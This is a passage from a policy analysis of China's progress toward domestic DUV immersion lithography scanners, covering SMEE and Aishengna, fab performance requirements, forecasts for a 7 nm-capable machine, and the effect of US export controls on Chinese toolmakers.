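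### From SMEE to Aishengna

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on scanners since 2002, when the government chose it to develop a Chinese DUV machine. In the early 2010s it sold some KrF scanners, which use 248 nm light, but discontinued them for lack of demand. It had a prototype scanner for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold almost no machines of that type. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese chip executive who said in 2023 that academics rather than industrial engineers had tested Chinese scanners, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in a fab.

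That year SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, the SSA800. No fab has put it into use, and an online claim that SMEE had succeeded soon disappeared. A December 2025 government contract for a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm is a better guide to what the company can deliver. That overlay is six times looser than that of ASML's current immersion scanners. In November 2026 SMEE exhibited new machines and said that over 90% of their key components were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Local sourcing is good for security of supply, but it doesn't measure how well the machines print.

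Yuliangsheng, a SiCarrier subsidiary that reportedly started in 2022, has moved faster. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner and hoped to use it on production lines from 2027. The newspaper compared the scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, which ASML designed for 32 nm-class chips in 2008.

The next step came in July 2026, when The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion scanners. Reuters identified it the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report carried as The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The public evidence varies a good deal in strength:

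| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Aishengna dates from August 2023, has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan of registered capital, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng | Corporate and recruitment records |
| It has begun production with teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE | One unnamed person, in Reuters |
| It plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 | The Information |
| SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will receive machines in 2026 | Two unnamed people, in The Information |
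| It has already delivered the first five | A DIGITIMES report, one day after Reuters described deliveries as still to come |

Neither Aishengna nor any of the three chipmakers has confirmed any of this. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports completed deliveries. It may be right, since the first machines could have left the factory before Reuters' source knew, but the report is not enough to establish that they were delivered.

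The machine can reportedly print 28 nm chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. James reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that supplier delays limited 2026 production to about five machines. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

### What a fab needs from a scanner

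A scanner can print a pattern that becomes a functioning chip and still be unsuitable for a fab, which needs it to do so thousands of times a day at a predictable cost. JP Morgan's analysts made this point about the Aishengna machine, listing yield, overlay, throughput and reliability as the things that matter. Aishengna has not published figures for any of them.

ASML's current immersion scanners process 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm, according to James. That is looser than the 1.4 nm ASML achieved on its NXT:2000i, probably because the larger figure describes how well two different machines match. Every scanner distorts the pattern slightly in its own way. If two machines have independent errors of 2 nm each, a layer from one will typically miss a layer from the other by:

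√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 nm

A fab can avoid this by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for all its critical layers, but then the wafer has to wait whenever that scanner is busy or broken. A Chinese scanner therefore has to match the ASML machines already in the fab, or the fab can use it only for layers where alignment matters less.

A scanner's daily output is its hourly speed multiplied by the hours it runs. An ASML scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour and runs 95% of the time completes about 7,500 exposures a day. A Chinese scanner that exposed 150 an hour and ran 60% of the time would complete about 2,200. A fab would need more than three of them to match one ASML scanner, along with the clean-room space and staff to run them.

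A wafer of 7 nm chips needs 34 immersion exposures, according to the earlier estimate. If a scanner ruins 0.1% of chips at each exposure, 97% survive all 34, but if it ruins 1%, only 71% do. Even the less reliable scanner might be good enough for 28 nm chips, which have far fewer critical layers. Chinese toolmakers have not had a common way to show such reliability. The country's first quality standard for chipmaking equipment appeared only in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* (2026).

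Still, a small number of mediocre scanners could matter for AI. Aishengna's plan would give China about 25 by the end of 2027. At a quarter of an ASML machine's full speed, they could expose 190,000–440,000 wafers a year at 7 nm, depending on whether each wafer takes 80 exposures or 34. That is 26–61% of SMIC's expected advanced capacity for 2026. The calculation assumes that the machines are accurate enough for multi-patterning, which nobody has shown.

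### When China might have a 7 nm scanner

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast when Chinese immersion scanners capable of 7 nm production would enter large-scale commercial use, using the same two methods as its EUV forecast. The first two rows below cover the industry as a whole, and the other two compare particular machines.

| Chinese starting point | Time added | Result |
|---|---|---|
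| SMEE's founding in 2002 | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2032 |
| SMEE's first KrF scanner in 2011 | 27 years, from ASML's first KrF scanner (1991) to 2018 | 2038 |
| Yuliangsheng's prototype in 2025, similar to ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 years, to ASML's NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2033 |
| The same prototype | 11 years, to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 2036 |

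The midpoints are 2035 and 2034.5, and the forecasters describe the results as clustering around 2035. Some press accounts give other years. The headline of James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026), for example, gives "by 2038" for the first viable machine, the latest of the four dates.

The news since June suggests a date only one year earlier, if its unnamed sources are right. The forecasters expected Yuliangsheng to be commercially producing a machine like the NXT:1950i, which they say first shipped in 2009, by 2027. If Aishengna is already producing one in 2026, the same method gives 2032 (2026 + 6) to 2035 (2026 + 9).

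Other forecasters expect faster progress. UBS thinks China could reach high-volume production of immersion scanners between 2028 and 2031, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. These dates don't necessarily contradict the AI Futures Project's, because China could build many scanners for 28 nm chips before it had one that a fab would trust to make 7 nm chips.

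ASML's history may also overstate how long China will need. Between 2007 and 2018 ASML's customers were moving through several generations of chips, and few would have bought a 7 nm scanner much earlier, so part of those 11 years reflects a lack of demand. China needs the machine now. But ASML had experienced customers and the world's best suppliers, and SMEE's record since 2002 suggests that state support cannot easily make up for lacking them. Limited 7 nm production seems plausible in the early 2030s, with large-scale commercial use somewhat later.

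### "Small, fragmented, and weak"

In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and leaders of Naura, YMTC and the design-software firm Empyrean called China's chipmaking equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. They complained that public money went to too many competing projects and wanted a single national effort. They also pointed out that ASML is "merely the integrator" of parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, so China has to copy ASML's supply chain as well as its machines.

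Others in the industry describe the same problem as the executives, who had a reason to stress weakness because they were asking for state money. An industry association official said in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) that China has about ten developers of lithography machines and often more than ten firms for each of the other types of tool. Naura and AMEC have begun buying smaller rivals. James regards Aishengna as the first result of the pressure to consolidate, but the company dates from 2023, so the plan may be older than the executives' appeal.

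The same group of executives wants China to have a stable 14 nm production line and a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment by 2030. A trial line by then would fit the AI Futures Project's range of dates for commercial production.

AI could shorten the work on software and simulation, but engineers would still have to polish lenses, run machines for months and find out why they fail. If software and simulation took up 30% of a ten-year programme and AI made that part five times faster, the programme would still last 7.6 years. There is little public evidence that AI has saved Chinese toolmakers any time.

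### Whether the controls sped up replacement

Chinese toolmakers used to struggle to find fabs that would test their machines, according to CSET's earlier study. The controls gave fabs a reason to test them. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Reuters that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". ASML has given similar warnings.

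Fear of controls was enough to change some companies' behaviour. According to CSIS, YMTC began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but the US government had recently cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers.

Some evidence suggests that China would have built up its own toolmakers without American controls. A government roadmap from 2015 called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines by 2020, immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. CSIS found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment without any American controls.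 And the controls took away help that Chinese firms had been receiving, including American components and expert advice.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, studies a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. It compares the restricted goods with similar ones that the rule narrowly left out. Chinese firms affected by the rule increased research spending by 49% and patenting by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, whose position most resembles that of Naura or AMEC today, more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods.

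This is the best evidence that controls encourage substitution, but it comes from a milder rule on a much wider range of products. Patents also measure effort better than success, since a Chinese firm can file many patents on a scanner that no fab will use.

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) suggests that Chinese fabs first responded to the recent controls by turning to ASML and Tokyo Electron rather than to Chinese toolmakers. The paper used monthly trade data up to August 2024 to compare products under American controls with other products. It found that other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%. Chinese toolmakers sold at most about the same amount at home in 2024, since even a 23% share of that year's $49.5 billion market would have been $11.4 billion.

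The data end before the jump in localisation in 2025, and stockpiling may also explain part of that jump. Once fabs had stockpiled foreign tools, they bought fewer of them, which raised the Chinese share even without extra Chinese sales. For example, domestic sales of $10 billion would be 20% of the 2024 market but 23% of a $44.3 billion market, the size Goldman Sachs expects for 2026.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) provides some evidence that American restrictions hurt China. American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in the affected technologies compared with other fields. The drop suggests that less American knowledge was reaching China, but the study covers many technologies besides chipmaking.

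The controls probably sped up the adoption of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines, which were good enough to use once fabs had a reason to try them. The controls' effect on lithography is harder to judge. SMEE had been missing its targets for years before the controls, and China also missed its 2025 target for immersion scanners. But SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng and Aishengna were all founded after September 2020, when the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC and Huawei turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers. Because that cutoff was a separate restriction on Huawei's chip supply, Huawei would have had much the same reason to want a Chinese scanner without the equipment controls.

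A control can be worthwhile even if it leads China to replace foreign tools sooner. Suppose China would have a reliable 7 nm scanner in 2035 without further restrictions, and a complete ban on foreign scanners in 2027 brought that forward to 2032. The ban would still deny China new scanners for five years. If the allies waited until 2032, the ban would deny China new scanners for three years at most, and China would have kept buying from ASML in the meantime.
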